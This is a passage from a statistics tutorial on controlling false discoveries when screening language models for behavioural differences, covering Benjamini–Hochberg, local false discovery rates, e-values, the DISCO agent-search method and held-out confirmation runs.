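The BH cutoff is higher when there are more real differences to find. If the models truly differed on 200 cues, BH at 10% would set its cutoff at about 0.014 and keep about 126 real differences and 11 false ones. If they differed on only 10 cues, the cutoff would fall to about 0.0002, and BH would keep about 2 real differences and usually no false ones. The researcher doesn't need to know in advance how many real differences there are. Bonferroni would use a cutoff of 0.00005 in both cases.

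More data would help more than a different correction. With 164 prompts per cue instead of 82, BH at 10% would keep about 34 of the 40 real differences and 3 or 4 false ones. With 82 prompts, doubling the tolerated false discovery rate to 20% would raise the number of real differences kept only from about 14 or 15 to 20.

### Which error rate suits which decision

Controlling the family-wise error rate makes sense when each difference will stand as a separate claim and one false claim would do serious harm. This applies to a company that publicly accuses a provider of changing how its model treats one group of users, or a developer who will delay a release if any difference appears. The cutoffs are less strict when there are few tests. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* applied Holm's method to sets of 24 tests, where the strictest cutoff is about 0.002, compared with 0.00005 for 1,000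 tests.

Controlling the false discovery rate suits a list of differences that will be used as a whole, for example to decide which 20 cues deserve further study. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) tested many associations between features of prompts and the results of automatically rewriting them. It used BH to map varied effects across many tasks, accepting some false associations in exchange. It calls the associations that passed BH "confirmatory", which seems too strong because BH only selects among results from the data at hand. They are discovered differences in the sense used here.

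The choice between Holm and BH matters less when effects are very strong. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) reports results under both methods for its comparisons of language models. One compared repeated answers from a single model with answers from two different models. The gap was positive on all 390 prompts and significant in all 13 languages under either method.

Choosing the level matters as much as choosing which error rate to control. Soloff, Xiang and Fithian (2022), in *The edge of discovery*, interpret a false discovery rate of 5% as a willingness to follow up one false lead for every nineteen real ones. There is no special reason to use 5% here, since a false lead may waste ten minutes of checking or a month of retraining. The researcher also has to decide which tests to count in *m*, which can change the cutoff as much as the level does.

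### An average over many screens

The guarantee applies to the share of false differences averaged over many repetitions of the screen, so any one list can have a higher or lower share. In the running example, if the cutoff stayed at 0.0016, about 21% of screens would list no false differences, and about 20% would list three or more on a list of about 16. The researcher can't tell from the list which kind of screen produced it.

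Dependence between tests can make this variation extreme even while the guarantee holds. If 1,000 cues pick out exactly the same prompts, every test gives the same p-value. If the models also do not differ, BH at 10% keeps all 1,000 differences when that p-value is 0.1 or less, and none otherwise. The false share is then 100% in a tenth of screens and zero in the rest, which averages 10% and is within the guarantee. Real cues overlap much less, but near-duplicates have the same effect on a smaller scale.

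Because the false discovery rate counts an empty list as zero, a rate of 10% doesn't mean that lists with at least one difference are 90% correct on average. When two models behave identically, BH at 10% will still report differences in up to 10% of screens, and all of them will be false. This hardly matters in the running example, because BH almost always finds something, but it matters a great deal when a developer compares two versions of a model that may not differ at all.

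*On the Benjamini–Hochberg method* gives a practical rule for when the average describes a single list well. If there are many hypotheses and BH rejects a substantial proportion, say a tenth, the false share in that list should be very close to the false discovery rate. If BH rejects only one in a thousand, there is no such assurance. The running example rejects 1.6%, which is closer to one in a thousand than to a tenth. The rule also requires the p-values to be close to independent, as the duplicated cues example shows.

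Without further assumptions, the false discovery rate gives only a weak bound on the errors in a single list. The probability that at least half the list is false is at most twice the false discovery rate, so BH at 10% limits it to 20%. A researcher who needs a stronger guarantee can use a method that bounds the false share of the actual list with a stated confidence. Hemerik demonstrates one on 4,088 p-values from a data set on the production of riboflavin (vitamin B2). With 95% confidence, at least 90 of the 100 smallest p-values corresponded to real effects. A related method that controls the family-wise error rate identified only 54 individual effects. The first method's bounds hold for every possible subset at once, so the researcher can choose which part of the list to examine after seeing the results. On the property sales data, however, this method found nothing beyond what family-wise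 control had found.

### The weakest difference on the list

Even a list with exactly the promised false share contains differences of very uneven quality. In the running example, BH at 10% keeps cues with p-values from almost zero up to about 0.0016. To find how often a cue right at the cutoff is false, consider only p-values very close to 0.0016. The p-values of the 960 null cues spread evenly, so their density there is 960. The p-values of the 40 real cues crowd towards zero, and near 0.0016 they are about 68 times as dense as evenly spread ones, which gives 40 × 68, or about 2,730. The chance that a cue at this point is false is therefore

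960 / (960 + 2,730) ≈ 26%.

For a cue with a p-value of 0.00005, the same calculation gives about a 3% chance of a false discovery. The average across the list is about 10% because low chances for the strongest entries offset higher chances for the weakest. At a BH level of 20%, the weakest entry would have about a 48% chance of being a false discovery.

This chance is the local false discovery rate. In general, it equals π₀/f(*t*), where π₀ is the share of null hypotheses that are true and f(*t*) is the density of all the p-values at *t*, relative to an even spread. Soloff and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated simulations from Benjamini and Hochberg's original paper. In some settings, BH at 5% controlled the false discovery rate, but the last difference it kept was false more than 30% of the time.

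Researchers who want a figure for each difference often report a q-value, which John Storey introduced in 2002. The q-value of a difference is the lowest level at which the procedure would still keep it. When the procedure is plain BH, this is just the adjusted p-value described earlier. Storey's version also estimates π₀, which BH in effect takes to be 1. The estimator uses the fact that real differences seldom produce large p-values, so nearly all the p-values above some point λ come from true null hypotheses:

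π₀ ≈ (1 + number of p-values above λ) / ((1 − λ)*m*).

With λ = 0.5, about 481 of the 1,000 p-values in the running example would lie above 0.5, which gives an estimate of about 0.96, give or take 0.03. The researcher could then run BH at 10%/0.96, or 10.4%, which adds almost nothing. The estimate is more useful when real differences are common. If the models differed on half the cues, the researcher could run BH at nearly 20% while keeping the false discovery rate at about 10%. The estimate is unreliable on very short lists. Two of the ten p-values in the earlier example exceed 0.5, so the estimate is 3/5, and BH at 0.05/0.6 would keep a sixth cue based on a count of just two p-values.

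A q-value describes a cue together with all the cues that have smaller p-values, so it isn't the chance that the cue itself is false. The deadline cue in the first example had a p-value of about 0.03. As one of the 1,000 cues, it would have a q-value of about 0.5, because about half of all cues with p-values up to 0.03 would be false. But the chance that this particular cue is false would be about 85%. Xiang, Soloff and Fithian (2025), in *A frequentist local false discovery rate*, warn that reading q-values as the error chance of single findings makes researchers systematically overconfident, often severely. In their simulation of 3,000 tests, 150 of them with real effects, the q-values consistently understated how often the null hypothesis was true.

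The original definition of the local false discovery rate treats the truth of each null hypothesis as random. Many researchers find that hard to accept, since two fixed models either differ on a cue or they don't. Xiang and colleagues instead define the rate as the share of true null hypotheses among all the tests that could produce a given p-value. The formula hardly changes, and it applies to 1,000 fixed cues without prior probabilities. *A Local False Discovery Rate Framework for Compound p-values* (2026) extends a cautious upper bound on this share to certain cases in which the p-values of true null hypotheses follow different distributions. That could be useful in screens where some cues have many more prompts than others.

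The local rate is hard to estimate, though, because the researcher must estimate the density of p-values near the cutoff, and in the running example only about 16 of the 1,000 lie below it. Xiang and colleagues say that the estimate needs many tests, fairly mild dependence between them and some assumption about the shape of the density, for instance that small p-values are more common than large ones. The estimate also doesn't use what the researcher knows about a particular cue. If developers retrained a model to be careful about medicine, a difference on medical prompts is more believable than one on prompts that mention a colour, even when the p-values match. It may then be better to estimate the rate within a smaller group of similar cues.

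Soloff and colleagues propose a rule that controls the chance that the last difference kept is false, without estimating the density directly. It chooses the k that minimises p(k) − ℓk/*m*, where ℓ is the highest chance the researcher will accept, and keeps the first k differences, or none if this expression is never below zero. On the ten p-values, it keeps two cues at ℓ = 0.05, five at 0.1 and six at 0.2. The proof assumes independent tests, and in simulations the chance rose above the target when tests were correlated.

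The right ℓ depends on the harm of keeping a false difference relative to the benefit of keeping a real one. If this ratio is ω, Soloff and colleagues show that the researcher should keep a difference only when its chance of being false is at most 1/(1 + ω). For ω = 4, the limit is 20%, and the list in the running example would contain about 12 real differences and 1 false one. If the benefit is instead nine times the harm, the limit rises to 90%. The p-value cutoff is then about 0.046, so the researcher should follow up nearly everything on the uncorrected list.

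## Which hypotheses count, and what if the list grows during the search?

BH requires *m*, the number of hypotheses in the family. For a fixed screen of 1,000 cues, *m* seems to be 1,000, but the tests that belong in the family change if a researcher repeats the screen for several topics and measures, drops some tests along the way, or lets a language model propose new hypotheses during the search. Adding hypotheses during the search also makes BH hard to use at all.

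### One family or many?

Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, tested whether language models answer people differently depending on their names. They sent three models identical requests for advice in nine domains, such as employment and health, preceded by Chilean names associated with high or low social status. Their audit compares users rather than models, but they faced the same choice of which hypotheses to correct together. For each domain and model, they tested which nouns and adjectives appeared more often in the answers to one group, and ran BH at 5% over the words in that comparison. They state that they did not correct across domains, models and measures, and they treat any pattern across domains as descriptive.

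Nine domains and three models make 27 word lists for social status alone. If names made no difference anywhere and the lists were independent, applying BH at 5% to each list could still produce at least one list with a false word about 75% of the time.

The audit did not correct for multiple testing on its 12 other measures, which included sentence length, hedging words and a judge's rating of helpfulness. These measures give up to 324 tests for social status, and about 16 of them would have p-values below 0.05 by chance. The strongest result would probably remain significant after a correction for all 324. On employment questions, GPT-4o mini's answers to high-status names were more positive by 0.48 standard deviations. With about 350 answers, that corresponds to a p-value of roughly 0.00001, compared with a Bonferroni cutoff of 0.00015. The difference in hedging was only 0.23 standard deviations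 and would not remain significant. Both calculations treat the answers as independent, which is doubtful because they all respond to the same three requests.

The right family depends on the claim. A reader who wants to know which words differ in legal advice can treat the list of words tested there as a family. But the claim that employment stands out among the nine domains needs a family that includes all nine, because the researchers could have made the same claim about any of them.

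For future audits, Abeliuk and colleagues recommend hierarchical control, a method that Daniel Yekutieli published in 2008. The researcher arranges the hypotheses in a tree. In a comparison of A and B, the first-level hypotheses might be that the models differ at all on medical prompts, on legal prompts, and so on. The researcher runs BH on these broad hypotheses, then again on the individual cues within each topic that passed. Most topics without any difference drop out before they can produce false cues. However, a topic with one real cue among many may fail the first test, and the share of false discoveries over the whole tree can be somewhat higher than the level used in each run.

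### Tests that nobody reports

A family also includes any unreported test that the researcher would have reported if its result had been better. Suppose the researcher measures rudeness in three ways for each of the 1,000 cues and gives BH only the smallest of the three p-values. If the three measures were independent, a cue that makes no difference would pass a strict cutoff about three times as often as it should. BH at 10% would then have a false discovery rate of about 29%, and readers couldn't tell from the list. Real measures of rudeness overlap, so the increase would be smaller. The researcher can prevent the increase by multiplying each cue's smallest p-value by three before running BH, or by including all 3,000 tests in BH.

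Switching judges after a disappointing result has the same effect, as does changing the score at which an answer counts as rude or removing prompts that "didn't work". Removing duplicates and broken prompts before anyone has seen an answer is harmless, because the choice can't depend on the result.

Some choices made after seeing the data are also fairly safe. Abeliuk and colleagues considered more than one language model as judge, and for each rating they kept the one that agreed best with human annotators. Whether a judge found a difference between the groups played no part in the choice. But they advise researchers to choose the measures in advance, since reporting only those that gave significant results produces false positives.

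### How easy discoveries let false ones in

A family can also be too broad. Suppose model B uses bullet points and bold type far more than A, and the researcher adds 100 hypotheses about formatting to the 1,000 about cues. All 100 formatting differences are real and have p-values close to zero. The researcher now runs BH at 10% on 1,100 hypotheses.

| Family | p-value cutoff | Real cues kept, apart from formatting | False cues kept |
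|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 cues | 0.0016 | 14.5 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 cues and 100 formatting differences | 0.012 | 25 | 12 |
| 1,000 cues and 1,000 more that make no difference | 0.0006 | 10 | 1 |

With the formatting differences included, BH keeps about 137 hypotheses, of which 12 (9%) are false, so the guarantee holds. But 100 of the 137 are formatting differences that were obvious without a statistical test. All 12 errors are among the other 37, the cues the researcher cares about, so about a third of those are false. The formatting differences add no errors themselves, but they lengthen the list, which raises the number of errors BH allows. The weakest cue on the list has about a 69% chance of being false, compared with 26% without the formatting differences.

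Running BH separately on the formatting hypotheses and on the other cues solves this problem. The cutoff for the other cues stays at 0.0016, and a reader who looks only at that list still gets the promised share of false discoveries. Separating families also helps when many extra cues have little chance of mattering. As the last row of the table shows, adding a thousand such cues to the same family would lower the cutoff, and the researcher would miss four or five more real differences.

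The researcher has to divide the hypotheses into families before seeing the p-values, because choosing a family to fit promising results can make almost any hypothesis pass. It also helps to have only a few large families. With many small ones, such as the 27 word lists, each may stay within its error limit while false findings build up across them.

### An agent that keeps searching

Many searches have no fixed list of hypotheses. For example, a language model agent (a program that chooses its own next steps) reads some answers, suggests that model B is curt with people in a hurry, tests this, and uses the result to decide what to try next. BH is poorly suited to such a search for several reasons.

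A hypothesis suggested by a set of answers tends to fit those answers, so a p-value computed from them is too small. Collecting fresh answers for each test fixes this. But the agent may keep collecting answers until the result looks significant, which statisticians call optional stopping. If it tests after each of five equal batches and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, it will reject a true null hypothesis about 14% of the time instead of 5%. In the running example, that would raise the number of false positives from 48 to about 136. With no limit on the number of batches, it would eventually reject every true null hypothesis.

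The number of hypotheses, *m*, is also unknown until the search ends and depends on the results, whereas BH treats it as fixed. An agent that succeeds early may spend the rest of its budget on that one idea, while an agent that doesn't may try hundreds of ideas.

### Evidence that multiplies

An e-value is a measure of evidence that suits this kind of search. It is never negative, and its expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true, so a large e-value is evidence against the null hypothesis. An e-value is like the money held by a gambler who started with $1 and bet against the null hypothesis at fair odds. If the null hypothesis is true, no betting strategy makes money on average, so ending up with $50 is good reason to doubt it.

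For example, suppose both models get the same deadline prompts, and the researcher suspects that B refuses more often. As in McNemar's test, only the prompts on which the models disagree count, and under the null hypothesis B is the one that refuses in half of them. Before seeing the data, the researcher bets that the share is 80%. Each case where only B refuses multiplies the stake by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each case where only A refuses multiplies it by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Under the null hypothesis, the average multiplier is exactly 1. In the earlier paired example, B alone refused 16 prompts and A alone refused 4, so the e-value is

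1.6¹⁶ × 0.4⁴ ≈ 47.

A bet on 70% instead of 80% would have given an e-value of 28. The e-value depends on how well the researcher guesses the size of the difference, but a poor guess weakens the evidence without making the test invalid.

If the null hypothesis is true, the chance of an e-value of 20 or more is at most 5%. The researcher can also multiply e-values from successive batches, provided each batch is fresh, because the product's expected value under the null hypothesis is still at most 1. The chance that the running product ever reaches 20 under the null hypothesis is also at most 5%, however many batches there are, so the agent can check after every batch and stop at any point. P-values can't be multiplied this way, because the product of two independent p-values falls below 0.05 about 20% of the time when the null hypothesis is true.

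Most standard tests produce p-values, but a formula called a calibrator turns them into e-values. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* uses

E = κp^(κ−1),

where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that the researcher chooses in advance. Its average over evenly spread p-values is exactly 1. Smaller values of κ correspond to more aggressive bets, which gain more from very small p-values and lose more on large ones.

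| p-value | E at κ = 0.5 | E at κ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.05 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 8 |
| 0.001 | 16 | 50 |

A p-value of 0.05 becomes an e-value of only about 2, so this conversion loses a lot of evidence.

### Choosing differences by their e-values

The e-BH procedure, which Ruodu Wang and Aaditya Ramdas introduced in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, sorts the e-values from largest to smallest. If E(k) is the k-th largest, it finds the largest k for which

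E(k) ≥ *m*/(kq)

and keeps the first k hypotheses. With 1,000 hypotheses at 10%, a single discovery needs an e-value of 10,000. Two discoveries need 5,000 each, and ten need 1,000 each.

*A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) gives a short proof that this controls the false discovery rate. If e-BH keeps *R* hypotheses, each has an e-value of at least *m*/(*Rq*), so 1/*R* is at most *q*/*m* times its e-value. Each false discovery adds 1/*R* to the share of discoveries that are false, so that share is at most *q*/*m* times the sum of the e-values of all the true null hypotheses. Each of these e-values has an expected value of at most 1, so if there are *m*₀ of them, the false discovery rate is at most *qm*₀/*m*.

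The proof does not require independence, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values even when the terms are dependent. The hypotheses can therefore share prompts, answers and a judge. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) notes that the guarantee also holds when the researcher uses the results to decide which hypothesis to sample next and when to stop.

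According to the same survey, the researcher doesn't have to keep everything that e-BH selects, which helps with the formatting problem. Any set of S hypotheses is acceptable if each e-value in it is at least *m*/(Sq). With 1,100 hypotheses and q = 0.1, a researcher could look at the results, drop the formatting differences, and report ten other cues as long as each has an e-value of at least 1,100. The survey says that no analogous result holds for p-values.

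For a fixed list tested once, though, e-BH is usually a poor choice. A single test would need a p-value of 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ at κ = 0.5, or about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ at κ = 0.2, to reach an e-value of 10,000, whereas Bonferroni at 10% requires only 0.0001. If the researcher converted all the p-values in the running example at κ = 0.2, e-BH at 10% would keep one or two real differences on average, compared with 14 or 15 for BH. *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (2025) points out that BH is a special case of e-BH, and according to *Active multiple testing with proxy p-values and e-values* (2025), so is every procedure that controls the false discovery rate. But this requires e-values built to match the procedure, which the simple calibrator doesn't provide.

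The e-value approach becomes more competitive when evidence arrives in batches. Three batches with a p-value of 0.001 each give a combined e-value of 15.8³, or about 3,950, at κ = 0.5. That is too small for a single discovery, but it is enough if at least two other hypotheses also reach 3,333, the threshold for each of three discoveries. If all three batches pointed the same way, pooling them into one test would give a p-value of about 10⁻⁸, which passes BH easily. But that p-value is valid only if the researcher had decided on three batches beforehand.

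An e-value from earlier data can also help a later search. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* describes using e-values as weights on p-values from a different data set, so that a hypothesis with strong earlier evidence can pass the test more easily.

### Why the length of the list still matters

The agent can choose hypotheses freely under e-BH, but the *m* in the formula has to be fixed in advance. The usual solution is to set an upper limit on the number of hypotheses and use that as *m*. If the limit is 1,000 and the agent tests only 200, every threshold is five times higher than with *m* = 200.

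Using the number of hypotheses actually tested invalidates the proof, because that number may depend on the e-values. Suppose the agent stops as soon as its newest hypothesis would pass e-BH at 10% on the current list. The first hypothesis needs an e-value of 10, the second 20, the third 30, and so on. If all the null hypotheses are true, the chances of passing can be as high as 1/10, 1/20, 1/30, and so on. Over 1,000 independent hypotheses, the chance of stopping with a false discovery could reach 53%.

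Online methods, designed for hypotheses that arrive one at a time, give each hypothesis a weight before the search starts. The weights add up to at most 1, and a hypothesis with weight *w* needs an e-value of at least 1/(*w*q) to count as a discovery on its own. The search can then continue without limit, but the weights must shrink. If they are proportional to 1/*k*², where *k* is the hypothesis's position in the sequence, the first hypothesis needs an e-value of about 16 and the hundredth about 164,000. Giving 1,000 hypotheses equal weights of 1/1,000 is the same as using ordinary e-BH with a limit of 1,000.

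### How DISCO searches

DISCO, which Google DeepMind researchers present in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, lets an agent use the number of hypotheses actually tested. It does this by restricting what the agent sees. The name stands for "Discovery through Iterative Search with COarsened *e*-processes", where an e-process is the running product of e-values for one hypothesis. The agent has a fixed budget of prompts, which it spends in batches:

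1. The agent proposes a new hypothesis or returns to an earlier one. Its memory starts empty each round. It sees the earlier hypotheses, how often it has tested each, and whether the evidence for each is weak, moderate or strong, but never the model's answers.
2. When a hypothesis is new, the agent fixes the statistical test and the null hypothesis before anyone writes a prompt. Later batches for that hypothesis use the same test.
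3. A separate language model call, which also sees no answers, writes a batch of new prompts.
4. The target model answers, an automatic rater labels the answers, and the test gives a p-value. The calibrator turns this into an e-value, which multiplies the hypothesis's running product.
5. If the product reaches 50, or the hypothesis has had three batches, the hypothesis is frozen and receives no more prompts. In the experiments, the agent also abandoned hypotheses whose product fell below 0.99.
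6. When the budget runs out, e-BH runs once on the final products, with *m* equal to the number of hypotheses tested.

The coarse labels make the last step possible. The agent receives only a range for each product, such as 0.99 to 50, so its decisions can't depend on the exact value within that range. Once the range is known, the length of the list gives no further information about the exact e-value of a true null hypothesis. The researchers can then simulate true null hypotheses to find the average e-value of those that stay below the ceiling, and the chance that one reaches it.

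In the simplest version, where the agent learns only whether a product has reached the ceiling, the false discovery rate is at most

q*a* + *Mh*.

Here *a* is the average e-value of a true null hypothesis that stays below the ceiling, taken at whichever permitted number of batches makes that average highest. *M* is the largest number of hypotheses the budget allows, and *h* is the chance that a true null hypothesis reaches the ceiling. With q = 5%, *M* = 30, κ = 0.5, a ceiling of 200 and three batches, the bound is 5.2%. With κ = 0.2 and a ceiling of 50, it rises to 12%. The researcher runs e-BH at a stricter level to get back to the intended rate.

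Finer labels can weaken the bound. With three categories instead of two, κ = 0.2 and a ceiling of 200, the bound reaches 28%, because an agent that can identify high products can also let them influence the length of the list. A larger search also needs a higher ceiling. With 1,000 possible hypotheses, even the settings that gave 5.2% would add 6 percentage points to the bound for null hypotheses that reach the ceiling.

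A second bound uses the results of the completed search and is often tighter. It assumes that no true null hypothesis reached the ceiling. In the experiments, the chance that one did was at most about 3% on average, so a stated false discovery rate of 10% could really be about 13%.

DISCO also assumes that the target model has no memory of earlier prompts and doesn't change during the search. A provider that updates its model halfway through would violate this. The p-values of true null hypotheses must also follow a known distribution. Tests on counts give p-values that can take only certain values, so the researchers add a random adjustment to spread them evenly. If the distribution is unknown, a simpler but much weaker bound of q + *M*/ceiling still applies. With q = 10%, 30 hypotheses and a ceiling of 50, that bound is 70%.

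### What happened with real models

The DeepMind team ran two text tasks and three image tasks. In one text task, the agent looked for dishes whose recipes were longer in French than in English. In the other, it looked for topics on which the model avoided hedging words. The image tasks looked for situations in which a model favoured certain cat colours, drew mostly right-handed people, or succeeded or failed at completing a symmetrical pattern. Budgets ranged from 400 to 900 prompts, enough for at most 8 to 30 hypotheses.

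Nobody has a complete list of what these models do, so the team estimated the false discovery rate by retesting each finding on about 100 new prompts. A finding counted as verified if its new p-value was at most 0.05. To estimate the rate, they mainly applied Storey's estimator to the new p-values. This estimate is rough for lists of about seven findings, although averaging over many runs helps.

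The team first tested five methods without statistical control, in which a language model mostly decided what counted as a finding. They estimated that these methods had false discovery rates of roughly 40% to 95%. Self-report, in which the target model is prompted to describe its own behaviour, performed worst on the text tasks. In one case of self-report, OpenAI's gpt-image-2 predicted that it would often fail on complex patterns or dark backgrounds, but it succeeded on 99 of 100 new attempts.

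Results varied widely depending on which model served as the agent. One method writes difficult test prompts and adapts them to earlier answers. On the recipe task, its false discovery rate was 83% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 8% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The order was reversed for the "investigator agent", which keeps a research log, at 19% with Gemini and 45% with Claude. A method's result with one model therefore doesn't reliably predict its result with another.

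Next, the team had each method spend half its budget finding hypotheses and the other half testing them on new prompts, then applied e-BH at 10%. False discovery rates fell sharply, but true discoveries also fell, by 36% on average. That drop combines the effects of having half as many prompts for exploring and having to meet the e-BH thresholds. Plain BH might have lost fewer true discoveries, because each hypothesis received a single test on fresh data, but the experiments did not include that comparison.

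| Method | Verified findings per run, text | False discovery rate, text | Verified findings per run, images | False discovery rate, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 1.0 | 93% | 3.6 | 67% |
| Investigator agent | 4.0 | 27% | 3.5 | 53% |
| Investigator agent with e-BH | 3.0 | 2% | 2.4 | 10% |
| Step-by-step search, *m* fixed in advance | 4.4 | 1% | 4.1 | 0% |
| DISCO | 7.1 | 0% | 6.9 | 1% |
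| Stop at an e-value of 10 | 7.9 | 1% | 5.9 | 1% |

DISCO found about 60% to 70% more verified behaviours than a similar search that fixed *m* in advance. This comparison is the fairest test of DISCO's main idea, but its figures average two versions of DISCO: one in which the agent saw only coarse labels, and one in which it saw exact e-values and summaries of the answers, with a guarantee that came from a different bound. The agent that saw only labels did better on the text tasks, with 8.9 verified findings against 5.3, mostly because of the hedging task, so hiding the answers did not seem to hurt the search.

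The rule in the last row declares a discovery as soon as a hypothesis's running product passes 10, with no correction for the number of hypotheses. It did slightly better than DISCO on text and slightly worse on images, with almost no false discoveries, which complicates the case for DISCO. The agents probably proposed many hypotheses that were true and easy to detect, leaving few false discoveries for a correction to prevent. In a simulation where real effects were rare, DISCO controlled the false discovery rate but the uncorrected rule did not. A screen like the running example, with 24 null cues for every real one, is closer to the simulation.

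Statistical control did not always bring the false discovery rate down to 10%. Self-report with e-BH still had an estimated rate of 29% on the handedness task (95% confidence interval 19% to 42%). The team suggests that some hypotheses were too vague to test consistently. If it is unclear exactly which prompts a hypothesis covers, the first test and the repeat may measure different things. Both stages also used the same agent and target model, so a repeated labelling mistake could make a false finding look verified.

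### From one model to two

All of these experiments audited one model at a time. A typical verified finding was that the image model drew more orange cats when the prompt described a gentle cat than when it described an aggressive one. To compare models A and B, the researcher would state each hypothesis about the pair, for instance that B refuses more deadline prompts than A, and send every new prompt to both, collecting two answers per prompt instead of one. The same mathematics applies if both models stay unchanged, since e-BH needs only a valid e-value for each hypothesis. The agent's tools already include Fisher's test and McNemar's test.

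The error rates and numbers of discoveries in these experiments may not carry over to comparisons between a model and a lightly retrained version of it. Most proposed differences could then be false and the real ones small, in which case the uncorrected rule would be riskier and DISCO would probably find fewer real differences.

Small batches also weaken paired comparisons if the researcher converts each batch's p-value to an e-value. If exactly one model refuses on only three of the 30 prompts in each batch, and that model is always B, the one-sided p-value from McNemar's test is 0.125, which becomes an e-value of 1.4 at κ = 0.5. After three batches, the product of the e-values is only 2.8. Betting on each disagreement directly, as in the 80% example, would give an e-value of 1.6⁹, or about 69, from the same nine refusals.

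## How does a held-out confirmation run work?

DISCO writes new prompts for each hypothesis during its search. In a simpler design, the researcher sets aside part of the prompt bank, called the held-out set or holdout, and screens the rest. After the screen is finished, the researcher tests any differences found on the held-out set. A difference that passes this second test is a confirmed difference.

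### The steps

1. Split the prompt bank at random into a screening part and a holdout, keeping near-copies of a prompt together.
2. Screen all the cues on the screening part and carry forward those that pass.
3. Freeze each surviving hypothesis. The researcher writes down which model should show more of the behaviour, the judge and its instructions, the decoding settings (such as temperature and maximum length), the test, its cutoff, and the smallest difference worth reporting.
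4. Collect fresh answers from both models to holdout prompts that contain a surviving cue.
5. Label the answers without telling the judge which model wrote them, and run the frozen tests.
6. Correct for the number of hypotheses carried forward, and report the failures along with the confirmed differences.

In the running example, an uncorrected screen of 1,000 cues flags 32 real differences and 48 false ones. Suppose the researcher retests these 80 cues on 82 new prompts each, with a one-sided cutoff of 0.05. A real difference passes about 88% of the time and a false one 5% of the time, so about 28 real differences and 2 or 3 false ones remain. The retest needs 80 × 82 × 2 = 13,120 answers, or 8% of the 164,000 used in the screen.

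About 50 cues fail the retest, and about 4 of those reflect real differences between the models. Failing is therefore weak evidence that the models behave alike, especially when the true difference is small. With 82 prompts per cue, the retest would detect a true gap of 10 points (20% against 30%) only 43% of the time. With 328 per cue, it would do so about 90% of the time. Since only 80 cues are retested, this larger retest would add only 32% to the number of prompts used in the screen.

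### New prompts as well as new answers

A researcher short of prompts might reuse the screening prompts and collect only new answers. This is enough for a claim about those prompts, but not about deadline prompts in general, because if the screening prompts happened to make B look stricter, they would do so again.

The number of false differences that pass a retest on the same prompts depends on ρ, the share of the variance in the paired differences that lies between prompts. If ρ is 0.5 and each model answers each prompt once, about 14 of the 48 false differences would pass, compared with 2 or 3 on new prompts. If ρ is 0.2, the number falls to 5 or 6.

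*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* splits its data by prompt, so that all the answers to one prompt fall on the same side of the split. Splitting by answer would put very similar texts on both sides. Variations on one template should stay together for the same reason. Splitting the whole prompt bank once is also simplest. If the researcher split it separately for each cue, a prompt that mentions a deadline and looks like a test could be a screening prompt for one cue and a holdout prompt for the other.

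The retest needs fresh answers from both models. Reusing A's old refusal rate would halve the number of new answers needed, but half of the chance variation in the gap comes from A's answers. If A happened to refuse less often in the screen than its true rate, B would seem to refuse more than A in the retest too, and about 14 of the 48 false differences would again pass.

### Fixing the hypothesis before the retest

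The screen tests for gaps in either direction, but the retest should test only for a gap in the direction already found. Otherwise, a cue on which B refused more in the screen and A refused more in the retest could count as confirmed. Fixing the direction also raises the power of the retest from 80% to 88%, because a one-sided test has a lower threshold. Geneticists do the same. *Genome-Wide Association of Body Fat Distribution in African Ancestry Populations* counts a genetic variant as replicated only if its effect is in the same direction as before, and reports one-sided p-values for the follow-up.

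If the researcher hasn't fixed the judge, decoding settings and statistical test in advance, they can try several combinations on the holdout and keep the best. This does the same harm as unreported tests in a screen. With three independent attempts, about 7 of the 48 false differences would be confirmed.

The screening data can guide the design of the confirmation run. According to *Cross-screening in observational studies that test many hypotheses* (2017), researchers can use a small planning sample to order their hypotheses, choose the direction of each test and select the test statistics. The paper cites a study that used 10% of its data, about 13,800 pairs, for planning. The benefit of the better plan outweighed the loss from testing on a smaller sample.

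The alternative to a held-out run is to use all the data and correct for every analysis tried. *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* (2024) proposes such a correction, based on the smallest p-value across the analyses. According to the paper, both approaches have less power than an uncorrected test on the full data, but it does not establish which loses more. The correction requires a complete list of the analyses, which is hard to reconstruct when an agent has tried hundreds of them.

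Requiring a minimum effect keeps the researcher from confirming differences too small to matter. With 82 prompts, this requirement makes little difference, because an observed gap must already reach about 12 points to pass the 0.05 cutoff. With 1,000 prompts per cue, a gap of 3 or 4 points would pass, though few users would notice it.

A minimum effect can't replace the significance test, however. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) look for kinds of questions on which a single model makes more errors. Their holdout check requires the gap to have the same direction as before and be at least 10 points, with no significance test. They shuffled the errors to simulate audits with no real pattern. With BH at 10% as the screen, about 5% to 7% of these audits produced a discovery, and about 1.5% still had one after the holdout check. The check therefore removed roughly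 three quarters of the false discoveries, while a test at 0.05 would have removed about 95%. Their holdouts had 80 examples or fewer, and at that size a 10-point gap is no more than about one standard error.

To support the claim that the true difference exceeds some minimum, the researcher has to test against that minimum instead of zero. With a minimum of 5 points and 82 prompts, the observed gap would have to reach about 17 points, and the retest would detect the differences in the running example 67% of the time.

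### Correcting a second time

The retest at 0.05 gave a good list in the running example because 32 of the 80 candidates were real. If only 10 cues mattered, the screen would pass about 8 real differences and 50 false ones. The same retest would leave 7 real and 2 or 3 false, so about a quarter of the list would be false. If no cue mattered, the retest would confirm at least one false difference about 92% of the time.

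Running BH on the retest p-values solves this. In the running example, BH at 10% leaves about 27 real differences and fewer than 2 false ones. When no cue matters, the chance of confirming any cue is at most 10%.

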